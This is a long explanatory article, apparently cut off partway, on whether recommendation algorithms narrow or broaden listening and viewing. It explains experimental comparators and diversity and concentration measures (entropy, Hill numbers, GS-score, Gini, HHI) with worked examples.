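# Do recommendation algorithms narrow or broaden what people listen to? Metrics, experiments and their limits

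## Background: what it means for recommendations to narrow or broaden listening

A recommender is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually based on what that user and other people have played. Music services such as Spotify and Yandex Music use recommenders to fill home pages, playlists and continuous streams, and Netflix uses one to arrange the films and series on its home page. These catalogues are too large for anyone to look through, so the selection has a large effect on what people hear and watch. Since the early 2000s, critics and enthusiasts have disagreed about whether personal recommendations shrink or widen the range of what people consume. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three different quantities and from not saying what the recommendations are being compared with.

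### How a streaming recommender works

To make recommendations, a streaming service records each time a listener plays, skips or saves a track, or searches for something. Spotify uses these records to build a "taste profile", which it considers the most important input to its recommendations. It also uses the listener's age, language and rough location, and the music's genre and release date. Very little of this data consists of ratings. *The impact of algorithmically driven recommendation systems on music consumption and production* (Hesmondhalgh, Campos Valverde and colleagues, 2023), a survey of existing research for the UK government, notes that explicit ratings are rarer in music than in film, so music recommenders treat an unskipped track as a sign of approval.

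The software uses the log to predict a score for each listener and track, which is roughly how likely that person is to play the track through or like it. The main technique is collaborative filtering, which infers one person's tastes from the records of people whose plays overlap with theirs. If listeners who share your favourite artists also play a singer you have never heard, that singer's score rises for you. Many systems also use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place each track at a point in an abstract space, so that tracks with a similar sound or audience lie close together. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes one built by Yandex Music's engineers. They compute 256 numbers for each track from its first 90 seconds of audio and from text such as its title, artists and tags, and they train the system to move tracks with similar listening patterns closer together.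 A popularity list is a much cruder method that counts plays and recommends the same top items to everyone, or to everyone of the same age and country.

The system then ranks the candidate tracks, usually by eliminating some in stages. Engineers tested a system called *Gryphon* (2026) at a music service whose existing software used more than 15 separate programs to propose 10,000 tracks for each request. A preliminary model cut these to 3,000, and a final model put the remaining tracks in order. The listener gets the top tracks as a shelf of suggestions or a queue that starts playing automatically. Tracks can also move up for reasons other than taste. Under Discovery Mode, artists and labels can mark songs as priorities, which makes Spotify more likely to recommend them, and the company takes a commission on the resulting streams.

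The new plays and skips then enter the log, and the service retrains the model on them. Yandex does this almost continuously. The *Sona Technical Report* gives a median of 45 minutes from a listening event to an updated model in production. Spotify engineers explain in *Humans + Machines* that a listener's actions improve recommendations for all users, including that listener. This cycle, in which recommendations shape the choices that train later recommendations, is called a feedback loop.

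Two things affect the variety of recommendations from the start. First, most tracks on streaming services have few plays or none, as Hesmondhalgh and colleagues point out, so collaborative filtering has almost no data on them and plenty on hits. The resulting tendency to over-recommend popular items is called popularity bias. Scores based on the audio itself are not biased in the same way, since a sound file contains no play count. The second is peculiar to music. People want to hear the same tracks again, often while doing something else, so a recommender that repeats itself may be doing exactly what the listener wants. The *Sona Technical Report* describes a standing tension between familiar tracks, which reliably keep people listening now, and discoveries, whose benefits come later.

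### Three outcomes that can move separately

Suppose a service changes its recommender and somebody asks whether listening has become narrower. They could mean any of the following:

- **Individual diversity**: how varied one person's consumption is.
- **Between-listener difference**: how much consumption differs from one person to another. When it falls, people have become more alike, which is homogenisation.
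- **Catalogue concentration**: how unequally total plays divide among the items or artists available.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, gives a small example in which each user's listening broadens while the range of content played across the platform narrows. A platform has four users and four pieces of content, A, B, C and D. At first, each user plays a different item. After a recommender is introduced, all four users play both A and B.

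Each user now listens to two items instead of one, but the four users, who had nothing in common before, now listen to the same items. A and B each have half of all plays, while C and D, which each had a quarter, have none. Recommendations have therefore broadened listening as measured by the number of items each user plays, but narrowed it as measured by how plays are spread across items.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose all four users start by playing A, B, C and D equally, and a recommender then identifies each user's favourite and serves only that, so one user gets only A, the next only B, and so on. Each user's range falls from four items to one, and no two users have any items in common. Total plays are still spread evenly across the catalogue, so a chart of the service's overall listening would show no change.

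Between-listener difference and catalogue concentration need separate measures. They are easy to confuse because when everyone moves to the same hits, difference falls and concentration rises. But in the reversed example, the difference between listeners went from zero to its maximum while concentration stayed the same.

Whether listening has broadened also depends on what is counted. Holtz and colleagues distinguish how sales are spread across products from how varied the content is, and observe that a recommender could lead people to more obscure items that all resemble one another. A listener who moves from five famous rock bands to fifty unknown ones has broadened their listening if we count artists, but not if we count genres.

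### Two fears and a hope

Concern about narrowing predates music streaming. In *Democracy and the Internet*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) warned about people's growing power to filter what they see. Most of his examples were tools that users set up themselves, such as a website offering "Me Music", a radio station of the listener's own making, though he also mentioned a television recorder that learned its owner's tastes and suggested programmes. He argued that a free society needs people to come across material they did not choose and to have experiences in common. In the terms used above, the danger is that individual diversity falls and between-listener difference rises. Sunstein was writing about democratic debate, and his argument applies only partly to music, since missing a genre does not affect that debate the way missing the news does.

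The activist Eli Pariser gave this fear its present name, the filter bubble, and shifted the blame from users' own choices to the algorithm's. In The Marginalian's interview *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he defined it as "the personal universe of information that you live in online", which personalised filters build for each user, mostly without the user noticing. He said Netflix's mathematics was conservative, favouring a film that you will rate four stars over one with an even chance of five stars or one. Any system that ranks by expected rating would do the same, because the riskier film averages three stars. Such a system favours safe choices even when the listener would gladly take a few risks.

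The opposite fear is that everyone ends up with the same hits. Its economic basis is Sherwin Rosen's 1981 theory of superstars, which holds that when performers can serve one more listener at almost no cost, those who are only slightly better, or slightly better known, can take most of the market. Search that takes little effort strengthens this effect by making favourites easy to find, and popularity bias may strengthen it further. Spotify says that when many users pick a particular search result, it becomes likelier to recommend that result to others who search for similar things. Hesmondhalgh and colleagues quote warnings to a British parliamentary committee that algorithms might "reduce new music discovery, homogenise taste and disempower self-releasing artists". These warnings cover all three outcomes: the range of each person's listening, how similar listeners are to each other, and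 the share of plays that goes to little-known musicians.

In contrast to both fears, some hope that recommendations will lead people to the long tail, the many items that each sell a little. Chris Anderson popularised the phrase in WIRED's *The Long Tail* (2004). He argued that record shops stocked hits because a CD had to sell at least two copies a year to justify its half inch of shelf. An online catalogue has no such limit, and recommendations can help people find its less popular items. His opening example was *Touching the Void*, a forgotten 1988 mountaineering book that found new readers a decade later, when Amazon's software began suggesting it to buyers of the bestseller *Into Thin Air*. It eventually outsold the bestseller by more than two to one.

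A new edition, shop displays and a film also helped the book sell. Anderson himself described a feedback loop in which sales led to recommendations and recommendations led to more sales. That loop moved the book out of the tail by making it a hit, which is the same process that people who worry about superstars have in mind.

Brynjolfsson, Hu and Simester (2011), in *Goodbye Pareto Principle, Hello Long Tail*, tied the concentration of sales to search costs, the time and trouble of finding a product. On this account, more people will buy obscure products if they become easier to find. The superstar argument can start from the same premise and reach the opposite conclusion. How much tastes differ may explain which outcome occurs. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), surveying this debate in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, cite work by Catherine Tucker and Juanjuan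 Zhang, who found that information about popularity reinforces superstars where people want the same things but can benefit niche products where they do not. Another possibility in the same literature is that hits and obscure items both gain at the expense of moderately popular ones, the "middle tail". Theory alone does not settle which of these happens on a given service.

### Narrower than what?

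Comparing heavy users of recommendations with light users does not settle it either, because the two groups may have had different tastes to begin with. A randomised experiment, which technology companies call an A/B test, deals with this by assigning people to groups by lottery. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average in age, taste and everything else. If one group then gets a new recommender and the other does not, any later difference between them that is too large to be luck comes from the recommender. (The logic weakens if one group's behaviour affects the other's, for instance when the plays of both train a shared model. This is called interference.)

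Services run such tests all the time, mostly to answer other questions. *Gryphon* reports a seven-day test that randomly assigned users of a music service to the old or the new system. Total listening time was 0.25% higher with the new system, a difference that could be due to chance. The *Sona Technical Report* gives a 6.3% gain in listening time from Yandex's test of Sona on smart speakers. Neither figure measures variety, since people can listen for longer to more artists or to fewer.

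An experiment measures the difference between two conditions. The comparator is what the control group gets in place of the tested recommender. Researchers can choose from several comparators, each suited to a different question.

- **No recommendations.** This comes closest to what people usually mean when they ask whether recommenders narrow listening. It is also hard to arrange. On Yandex's My Vibe stream, where playback begins without the listener choosing anything, removing the recommender would leave silence.
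- **Random items.** These show what any suggestion does, however poor. They are varied by construction, so almost any recommender may look narrow beside them.
- **A popularity list.** This isolates the effect of personalising. The list is the same for everybody, or for everybody in a demographic group, so it pushes people together.
- **Human curation.** Editors pick the tracks, as on Spotify's Rap Caviar playlist. Hesmondhalgh and colleagues stress that such playlists are among the most influential recommendations in music and that complaints about "the algorithm" often confuse the two. The line is blurring, though, since Spotify also has personalised playlists that combine editors' choices with algorithmic ordering.
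- **An older algorithm.** This captures only what the latest improvements add. Both groups already live with a recommender, so it cannot reveal what recommenders as such have done.

A study of video shows how much the choice of comparison matters. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model of what two million American Netflix users choose to watch to estimate what would happen if other systems replaced the current recommender. Random recommendations would cut engagement by 16% and make consumption only slightly more diverse. A popularity-based system would cut engagement by 12%, and matrix factorisation, the form of collaborative filtering that Netflix used about a decade earlier, would cut it by 4%. Both would make consumption much less diverse. These results come from simulations, not a trial, although the model's predictions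 about how viewers substitute one title for another closely matched the results of a randomised experiment.

By these estimates, Netflix's recommender narrows viewing very slightly compared with random suggestions, but broadens it a great deal compared with a popularity list or the recommender's own predecessor. Whether recommendations narrow listening likewise depends on what they are compared with.

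When Holtz and colleagues tested personalised podcast recommendations on Spotify, the control group saw the same shelf in the same place, but filled with the podcasts most popular among people of their own gender, age group and country. This design measures the effect of personalised recommendations compared with popular ones, not compared with having no shelf.

### What a service shows and what people play

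Exposure is what the recommender shows or queues, and consumption is what people play, from any part of the service. A recommender controls exposure directly, but it controls consumption only as far as people follow its recommendations. If Netflix replaced the famous titles on its home page with obscure ones that nobody wanted, viewers could search for the famous ones or stop watching, and the spread of viewing across titles might hardly change.

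In a 2025 experiment on Netflix, another video study, Aridor and colleagues measured how concentrated both recommendations and plays were across titles. The control group kept an older version of the recommender while other subscribers received updates. On a standard concentration index, the updates made recommendations 5.7% less concentrated and plays 1.2% less concentrated. Measuring only the home page would have shown the right direction but overstated the change in viewing nearly fivefold.

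The error can also be in the opposite direction, if a show that someone discovered through a recommendation leads them to search for similar ones later. A study that counted only clicks on the recommended shelf would miss those plays. For this reason, Holtz and colleagues used a field in Spotify's data that identifies where in the app each podcast stream began, which let them separate plays that started in the recommendations section from plays that started in search or the user's own library.

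The gap between exposure and consumption is probably smaller for music, at least on continuous streams. A Netflix viewer has to pick a title to watch it, whereas on a stream like My Vibe the next track starts by itself, and a listener who is busy cooking has to act to stop it.

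## Measuring how varied one person's listening is

The simplest measure of how varied one person's listening is would be the number of genres among everything they played in a month, from any part of a service. But that number is two both for someone who divides their listening equally between rock and jazz and for a rock fan who played one jazz track to the end. Researchers therefore often use Shannon entropy, which also depends on how evenly the plays are spread across genres.

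### Entropy and the effective number

To calculate entropy, multiply each genre's share of the plays by the natural logarithm of that share, add up the results and reverse the sign:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + …)

Suppose 70% of someone's plays are rock, 20% metal and 10% jazz. The three terms are about 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to an entropy of 0.80. A listener who played only rock would score 0, and one who played all three genres equally would score ln 3, or 1.10, the maximum for three genres.

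An entropy of 0.80 is hard to picture, and the figure depends on the base of the logarithm. In base 2, the same listener scores 1.16. Raising e to the power of the original entropy solves both problems and gives the effective number of genres. Here exp(0.80) is about 2.2, so this person's listening is as varied as that of someone who plays 2.2 genres equally.

Ecologists use the same formula for the mix of species in a habitat. Jost argues in *Entropy and diversity* that the effective number is the diversity itself, while entropy is only an index of it, as a sphere's radius is an index of its volume. A community of 16 equally common species is, in the ordinary sense, twice as diverse as a community of eight. The effective number also doubles, but entropy rises by only a third, from 2.08 to 2.77.

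This matters when reading experiments that report percentage changes in average entropy, as Holtz and colleagues do for podcasts. A 10% fall would take the rock fan above from 2.2 effective genres to 2.1, a loss of 8%, but it would take someone who listens equally to 16 genres down to 12 effective genres, a loss of 24%.

The effective number belongs to a family known as Hill numbers, which differ in the weight they give to rare categories. A setting called the order, q, controls that weight. Raise each share to the power q, add up the results, and raise the total to the power 1/(1−q). (The formula breaks down at q = 1, but as q approaches 1 the result approaches the exponential of entropy.) Here are four orders for two listeners:

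| Order | What it amounts to | 70% rock, 20% metal, 10% jazz | 50% rock, 50% jazz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The number of genres, however rare | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | The exponential of entropy | 2.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 divided by the sum of squared shares | 1.9 | 2 |
| ∞ | 1 divided by the largest share | 1.4 | 2 |

The listener with three genres is more varied at orders 0 and 1, but less varied at order 2 and above. Such reversals are common in real data. In *Measuring diversity*, Leinster and Cobbold cite counts of sea-floor animals at 16 sites off Norway. For at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites, which site ranks as more diverse depends on the order. Leinster and Cobbold therefore recommend plotting the result for every order. Researchers who report only entropy give just the point at order 1. That choice is defensible, because Jost shows that order 1 is the only one that weighs each category exactly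 by its frequency. But a recommender could add a few rare genres to someone's listening while making their favourite more dominant, and whether their listening then counted as more or less varied would depend on the order.

### What counts as a category

None of these formulas specifies what to count, and the choice between artists and genres can reverse which of two listeners ranks as more varied. Someone who plays ten death metal bands equally has an effective number of 10 by artist but 1 by genre. Someone who plays five artists equally, each from a different genre, scores 5 either way.

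Even when measures count genres, the results depend on how finely those genres are divided. In *Understanding Musical Diversity via Online Social Media*, Park, Weber and colleagues (2016) studied the 50 most-played artists of each of 1,014 American users of Last.fm, a site that logs what people listen to. They scored each user with the same formula for broad genres and for subgenres. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be perfect agreement. People who had been to more concerts had less varied tastes by genre, but by subgenre the link was too weak to distinguish from chance.

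Finer categories also raise the score. If a service splits "rock" into "classic rock" and "indie rock", and the 70% rock fan plays both equally, their effective number rises from 2.2 to 3.6 even though their listening has not changed. This is harmless in an experiment where both groups have the same categories, but it rules out comparing one service's figures with another's.

Tags cause a subtler problem, because one item can have several. The podcast data of Holtz and colleagues had 13 category tags, and each podcast's creators chose which to apply. When a podcast had more than one tag, the researchers divided each stream equally among them. A single stream of *World's Best Parents*, which had four tags, therefore counted as a quarter of a stream each for comedy, education, family and stories. That stream has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39, the same as one stream each of four single-tag podcasts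 in different categories. A single stream of *Trial By Stone*, which had one tag, has an entropy of 0.

About 68% of podcasts had only one tag, so most plays create no entropy of this kind. But a recommender that steers people towards podcasts with fewer tags lowers their entropy even if they play just as many shows. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine how much of their result comes from this, but argue that a podcast with fewer tags probably does have less varied content. That argument is reasonable where the tags describe a real mixture of subjects, but weaker where one creator simply chose more tags than another.

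Music has the same difficulty. *On the genre-fication of Music* looked at the genres that listeners assigned to 995 music groups. Listeners placed ABBA in many different genres but mostly agreed on John Coltrane. If an analyst divided each play among the genres listeners had assigned, someone who listened only to ABBA would appear to have broader tastes than someone who listened only to Coltrane.

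### Why more plays look like more variety

The entropy of a log measures how varied the plays in that log are. Researchers usually want to know how the listener would divide their plays in the long run, and a short log understates how varied that division is.

A listener who likes two genres equally and picks between them at random each time has a true entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. After one play, the log contains only one genre, so the measured entropy is 0. After two plays, the measured entropy is equally likely to be 0 (both plays from the same genre) or 0.69 (one from each), so it averages 0.35. The average rises to 0.54 after four plays and 0.64 after ten, and approaches 0.69 without reaching it.

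Entropy calculated from a short listening log tends to be too low because chance makes the genre shares more uneven, and genres that the listener enjoys but has not played yet are not counted. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022) prove in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* that, for any set of true shares, the entropy of a sample is on average no higher than the true value.

This is a serious problem for tests of recommenders, because services design recommenders to increase plays. Suppose a new recommender doubles the number of podcasts each person plays from two to four and does nothing else. If everyone likes two categories equally, average measured entropy will rise from 0.35 to 0.54, a 56% increase that is entirely an artefact of the extra plays.

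Average entropy also depends on whether it includes people who play nothing. Their entropy is 0 by convention, so a recommender can raise the average by persuading more people to try podcasts. In the podcast experiment, Holtz and colleagues found that personalised recommendations raised average entropy across all users but lowered it among those who had played something.

Some of the link between plays and variety is probably real. *Measuring Diversity in Heterogeneous Information Networks* (2020), which calculates an effective number of tags for each listener in a music dataset, suggests that people who listen more have more opportunities to explore new categories. But entropy alone cannot separate this from the statistical effect.

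*Follow the guides* (Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues, 2021) divided the number of different songs each person played by their total plays, using a year of listening by 8,639 French subscribers to the music service Deezer. A score of 1 means the listener never repeated a song. Entropy tends to rise with the number of plays, but this ratio fell, because people go back to songs they have already played. Someone who picks at random from a personal library of 100 songs would score about 0.96 after ten plays and 0.10 after a thousand. So if a recommender only made people listen more, entropy would show broadening and this ratio would show narrowing.

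The ratio also does not reflect how repeat plays are spread across songs. Suppose two people each play ten songs a total of 100 times. One plays each song ten times, while the other plays one song 91 times and each of the others once. Both have a ratio of 0.1, but their effective numbers of songs are 10 and about 1.6. Many people's listening is closer to the second pattern. *Headphones on the wire (2017)* found that a large proportion of listeners concentrated their plays on a limited number of their songs, so the average number of plays per song described their listening poorly.

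### Correcting for the number of plays

The most direct remedy is to compare logs of equal length. In the method ecologists call rarefaction, the analyst draws the same number of plays at random from each person's log, calculates the score, and averages it over many draws. Leinster and Cobbold trace one version to work from the 1970s on the expected number of species in a sample of fixed size. For a genre with share p, the chance that it appears at least once in m plays is 1 − (1−p)ᵐ, and adding up these chances gives the expected number of genres. The listener with shares of 70%, 20% and 10% would show about 2.1 genres in five plays and 2.9 in twenty, so anyone comparing those two figures directly would wrongly conclude that they came from people with different tastes.

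Rarefaction makes the bias equal for everyone but does not remove it. The common length cannot exceed that of the shortest log, and with only two or three plays even very broad listeners look narrow. Holtz and colleagues use a related check, plotting entropy separately for people who streamed the same number of podcasts. But if the recommender changed how many podcasts people played, those with exactly three plays in one experimental group may be different sorts of people from those with three in the other, and the comparison loses some of the protection of random assignment.

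The alternative is to estimate the missing entropy and add it back. The best-known correction, Miller–Madow, adds (K−1)/2N, where K is the number of categories and N the number of plays. For the listener with two equal genres, it raises the average estimate after two plays from 0.35 to 0.60, and after ten plays from 0.64 to 0.69, the true value to two decimal places.

Those figures assume the analyst knows the listener has exactly two genres. *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator (2025)* notes that, when K is unknown, the natural substitute is the number of categories that appear in the sample, and *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences (2023)* defines the correction that way. After a single play that number is always one, so the correction is zero when the bias is worst. After two plays, the correction raises the average estimate only to 0.47. Using the full list of categories instead can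 make the estimate far too high. With 13 podcast categories and one play, the formula adds 6, although the entropy of 13 categories cannot exceed 2.56.

The correction works well only when plays greatly outnumber categories. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions (2014)* shows that if the number of observations grows only in proportion to the number of categories, the worst-case error of both the raw and the corrected entropy never shrinks to zero. The paper's guarantee for Miller–Madow requires at least 15 observations per category. For 13 podcast categories, that is 195 plays, far more than a newcomer to podcasts is likely to reach in a fortnight. If each track in a catalogue of tens of millions counts as a category, nobody could listen to enough.

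More elaborate corrections handle rare categories better. The Chao–Shen method, for example, uses the number of categories that appear only once in the sample. If there are many, the sample probably missed many more, and the method adjusts for them. Arora and colleagues compared six corrections and the raw calculation on word frequencies in five languages. Words are a reasonable stand-in for songs, since a few are very common and most are rare. Every correction except Horvitz–Thompson beat the raw calculation at every sample size they tried, from 100 words to 100,000. Horvitz–Thompson was the best for samples below about 2,000 words but gave values that were too high for larger ones.

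They also recalculated a published finding about the link between a noun's grammatical gender and the adjectives used with it, which had originally been measured as a difference between two raw entropies. With a better correction, the link shrank from 20% to 11% of its possible maximum in Italian and from 45% to 35% in Arabic, though it remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages. A small difference in entropy between groups with different numbers of plays may likewise overstate an effect on listening.

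The standard corrections also treat every play as a separate random choice, but someone who puts on a 12-track album makes one choice and generates 12 plays. Their log therefore contains less information about their tastes than its length suggests, and the corrected figure will still tend to be too low. The problem is likely to be worse on an automatic queue, where each track leads to a similar one.

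### Measures that depend on how alike the songs are

*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of what entropy doesn't measure. One person listens equally to two Beatles songs, and another listens equally to a funk song and a Gregorian chant. Counted by song, both have an entropy of 0.69. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) divides diversity into variety (how many types there are), balance (how evenly they divide) and disparity (how much they differ from each other). In these terms, entropy reflects variety and balance but not disparity. Grouping songs into genres helps, but every pair of genres then counts as equally different, so rock is as far from metal as from plainsong.

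The generalist-specialist score, or GS-score, is an attempt to include disparity. Waller and Anderson (2019), in *Generalists and Specialists*, devised it to study which communities people joined on the discussion site Reddit and the programming site GitHub, and Anderson and colleagues adapted it to songs on Spotify. It requires an embedding, whose list of numbers for each song is called a vector. The calculation has two steps. First average the vectors of all the songs the person played, counting each song as many times as they played it. If w is the number of plays of a song and s is its vector, the average is:

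μ = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Then find the cosine similarity between each song and that average. This is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The score is the mean of these similarities, again weighted by plays:

GS = (w₁ cos(s₁, μ) + w₂ cos(s₂, μ) + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

A lower score means more varied listening. A specialist's songs all point in roughly the same direction as their average, so the similarities are close to 1. The similarities are lower for a generalist, whose songs point in many different directions.

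Real embeddings have many dimensions (Spotify's had 40), but two are enough for an example. Suppose the funk song is at (1, 0) and the chant is at right angles to it, at (0, 1). A listener who plays each once has an average of (0.5, 0.5). Each song is 45 degrees from that average, and the cosine of 45 degrees is 0.71, so the score is 0.71. A second listener plays two Beatles songs once each, one at (1, 0) and the other about 37 degrees away at (0.8, 0.6). The average is (0.9, 0.3), each song is about 18 degrees from it, and the score is 0.95. The two listeners have the same entropy but different scores. The score also depends on how often each song is played. If the first listener plays the funk song nine times for every chant, the average moves to (0.9, 0.1) and the score rises from 0.71 to 0.91.

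When every vector has a length of 1, as in these examples and in Waller and Anderson's version, the score is simply the length of the average vector. It therefore runs from 0 to 1, although Waller and Anderson give the range as −1 to 1. They also show that its square equals the average similarity between two plays picked at random from the log. For funk and chant that is 0.5, because half of the time the two plays are the same song, with a similarity of 1, and half of the time they are at right angles. (The formula for Spotify does not require vectors of equal length, and without that condition neither result holds exactly.)

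Waller and Anderson checked the score against ordinary judgement with an online quiz, in which 144 people saw pairs of Reddit users and picked the more specialised user. Their picks matched the score nearly 90% of the time for the pairs whose scores were furthest apart. This is good evidence that the score works for Reddit communities, whose topics are usually clear from their names, but it applies less directly to songs.

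On Spotify, the GS-score had a correlation of −0.77 with entropy across genres. The correlation is negative because a low GS-score and a high entropy both mean variety. Anderson and colleagues infer that their results would probably have been similar with entropy. That is plausible, but the correlation leaves about 40% of the variation in one measure unexplained by the other, so the two could still give different results for the effect of a particular recommender.

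The GS-score also has the small-sample problem. A single play always scores 1, the narrowest possible result. Someone who likes the funk song and the chant equally will average 0.85 after two plays, although their true score is 0.71. Anderson and colleagues found that people who played few tracks were slightly more likely to look like specialists. To compare the same users over time, they replaced each person's raw score with a rank among people with a similar number of plays. This deals with the bias, but the ranks wouldn't change if a new recommender narrowed everybody's listening by the same amount.

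A month of listening gives a fairly noisy measure of how varied a person's listening is. Users' scores for July 2018 correlated at 0.72 with their scores for the next month and at 0.56 with their scores a year later. Most of the drop from a perfect correlation occurs within the first month, so much of it is probably noise rather than changing taste.

### Where the similarities come from

The GS-score's accuracy depends on the quality of its embedding. Waller and Anderson tested theirs with 4,392 analogies, such as identifying a city's basketball team given another city and its team. Their initial embedding got 30% right and the final one 72%, though either would have produced a GS-score for every user. They also found that small changes in the settings could sharply reduce the embedding's quality.

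Spotify's embedding came from more than 850 million playlists, mostly made by users. The training method, word2vec, was originally for language. Here it treats a playlist as a text and each song as a word, and learns to predict a song from those around it. Songs that often appear together end up close together, so two songs count as similar if people already group them, whatever they sound like. Two nearly identical folk songs in different languages may be far apart because few playlists contain both, and a person who listened to both would count as adventurous.

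This could also hide an effect of recommendations. Suppose a recommender introduces many jazz listeners to a style of electronic music, and they add it to their jazz playlists. The next version of the embedding will place the two styles closer together, so someone who plays both will look narrower than before. Anderson and colleagues used one day's version of the embedding throughout, which kept the scale from shifting during the study. That version still reflects any influence recommendations had on the playlists before that day.

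Villermet and colleagues, who decided against using an embedding, raise two further objections. The first is that embeddings are good at identifying a song's near neighbours, because recommendation depends on this, but the long distances may mean little. It is unclear what it would mean for metal to be further from jazz than jazz is from classical music, yet a listener counts as a generalist because of such distances. The second objection concerns "musical polycentrism", where a person has several favourite styles that are far apart. The average of that person's songs can fall in a region they never listen to. In two dimensions, someone who alternates between just two songs whose vectors are at right angles gets the same score, 0.71, as someone whose listening is spread evenly across an arc of about 160 degrees.

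Another approach is to choose the categories and the similarities between them explicitly. Rao's quadratic entropy is the average difference between two plays picked at random. It multiplies the shares of each pair of categories by the distance between them and adds up the results. Park and colleagues applied this to Last.fm, treating genres as close if the same people listened to both. They asked a musicologist, a music fan and a casual listener to rate the variety of 25 users' listening. By genre, their measure and plain entropy matched the average ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.95. By subgenre, the correlations fell to 0.87 for their measure, 0.79 for entropy and 0.46 for a simple count of subgenres. This suggests that accounting for similarity matters more when categories are finer. But the evidence is thin, because the sample was small and the three raters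 agreed far less about subgenres than about genres.

Leinster and Cobbold proposed a family of measures that account for similarity between categories and still give an effective number. For each category, they calculate how much of the listening is in that category or similar ones, so a category that is similar to many others adds less variety. If all categories are completely different, the measures equal the ordinary Hill numbers. This method largely solves the problem of splitting categories. When the service divided "rock" into two genres, the rock fan's ordinary effective number rose from 2.2 to 3.6. With Leinster and Cobbold's method, it rises only to 2.3 if the two new genres have a similarity of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

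Somebody has to choose the similarities, and the choice can reverse a result. In one of Leinster and Cobbold's examples, butterflies in a forest canopy were at least as diverse as those nearer the ground if every species counted as completely different. When species of the same genus were given a similarity of 0.5, which the two researchers call arbitrary, the butterflies near the ground were more diverse for most orders. They argue that diversity depends on which characteristics one cares about. Anyone making a claim about narrowing in music listening should therefore specify whether it concerns sound, audience, language or something else.

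Measures that compare songs only in pairs also miss some differences in variety, which van Dam illustrates with industries and the occupations they employ. A musical equivalent is two sets of three songs, with three tags per song. In the first set, all three songs have one tag in common, making seven different tags. In the second, each pair of songs shares a different tag, making six. Every pair has one tag in common in both sets, so Rao's measure gives the same result, although the first set is more varied.

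### Novelty, rediscovery and time

These scores depend only on how plays divide in a given period, so they don't measure whether the listener had heard the music before. Someone who plays the same 20 songs from five genres every week has the same genre entropy as someone who plays 20 new songs a week from those genres in the same proportions. *Familiarizing with Music (2025)* found a correlation of only 0.19 between people's declared interest in unfamiliar music and the entropy of their listening across clusters of music over six months. People who wanted new music did listen somewhat more broadly, but the breadth of someone's listening is a weak indicator of their interest in unfamiliar music.

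Rediscovery is even harder to detect. A song that someone loved ten years ago and had forgotten may mean more to them, when a recommender plays it, than a new song in a new genre. In a four-week log, like those Anderson and colleagues used, that song looks the same as one the listener has just heard for the first time.

The length of the period matters too. Suppose two people each split their listening equally between jazz and metal. One plays only jazz in the morning and only metal in the evening, and the other mixes the two all day. Over a month, both have a genre entropy of 0.69. Within a single session, the first has an entropy of 0 and the second still has about 0.69. A recommender that builds each queue around one mood could make the second person listen like the first. Entropy would then fall sharply when measured by session but stay the same when measured by month.

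## Measuring concentration across a catalogue and differences between listeners

To find out whether a service's audience as a whole is concentrating on a few artists, analysts add up everyone's plays and measure how unequally those plays are divided among artists. Measures of one person's listening cannot show this. Most of the analysts' tools come from economics, where economists use them to study incomes and market shares.

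### The Lorenz curve, the Gini coefficient and the HHI

Suppose a service has five artists, with 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 plays. Its Lorenz curve ranks the artists from least to most played and plots their cumulative share of plays against their cumulative share of the catalogue. The least-played artist, who makes up 20% of the catalogue, has 5% of the plays. The bottom 40% of artists have 15%, the bottom 60% have 30%, and the bottom 80% have 50%. If every artist had the same number of plays, the points would lie on a straight diagonal. The more unequal the plays, the further the curve falls below it.

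The Gini coefficient measures how far the curve sags. It is 1 minus twice the area under the curve, the formula used in *The reinforcing influence of recommendations on global diversification* (2011). The area here is 0.30, so the Gini is 0.40. Comparing artists in pairs gives the same figure. If you pick two at random, allowing the same one twice, their plays differ by 16 on average. The average artist has 20 plays, and 16 divided by twice that number is 0.40.

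The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares, here 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.325. This is the chance that two plays picked at random are of the same artist. Its reciprocal, about 3.1, is the effective number of artists at order 2. Squaring gives most of the weight to the most-played artists, and the top artist contributes 0.25 of the 0.325.

### Which items count

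Suppose the service adds five more artists and nobody plays them. The Lorenz curve is now flat at zero for the first half of the catalogue, the area under it halves to 0.15, and the Gini rises from 0.40 to 0.70. The HHI stays at 0.325 because the new artists' squared shares are all zero. In general, if a fraction f of the catalogue is played at least once and the Gini among those items is G, the Gini for the whole catalogue is 1 − f(1 − G). A service could therefore push its Gini close to 1 just by adding millions of tracks that no one plays.

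Unplayed items belong in the count if the question is how artists on the service fare, but they are irrelevant to whether listeners share the same few favourites. In either case, an experiment has to use the same list of items for both groups, or it can get the direction of the effect wrong. Suppose a new recommender adds one play for each of the five unplayed artists and changes nothing else. Over all ten artists, the Gini falls from 0.70 to 0.64. An analyst who counts only artists with at least one play would see it rise from 0.40 to 0.64 and conclude that the recommender had concentrated listening.

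The convention matters for individuals too. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates recommenders using data from Last.fm and Amazon. It calculates one Gini for the whole system over all items, and one for each user over only the items that user has consumed. On the per-user Gini, someone who plays one artist all year scores 0, the same as someone who plays a hundred artists equally.

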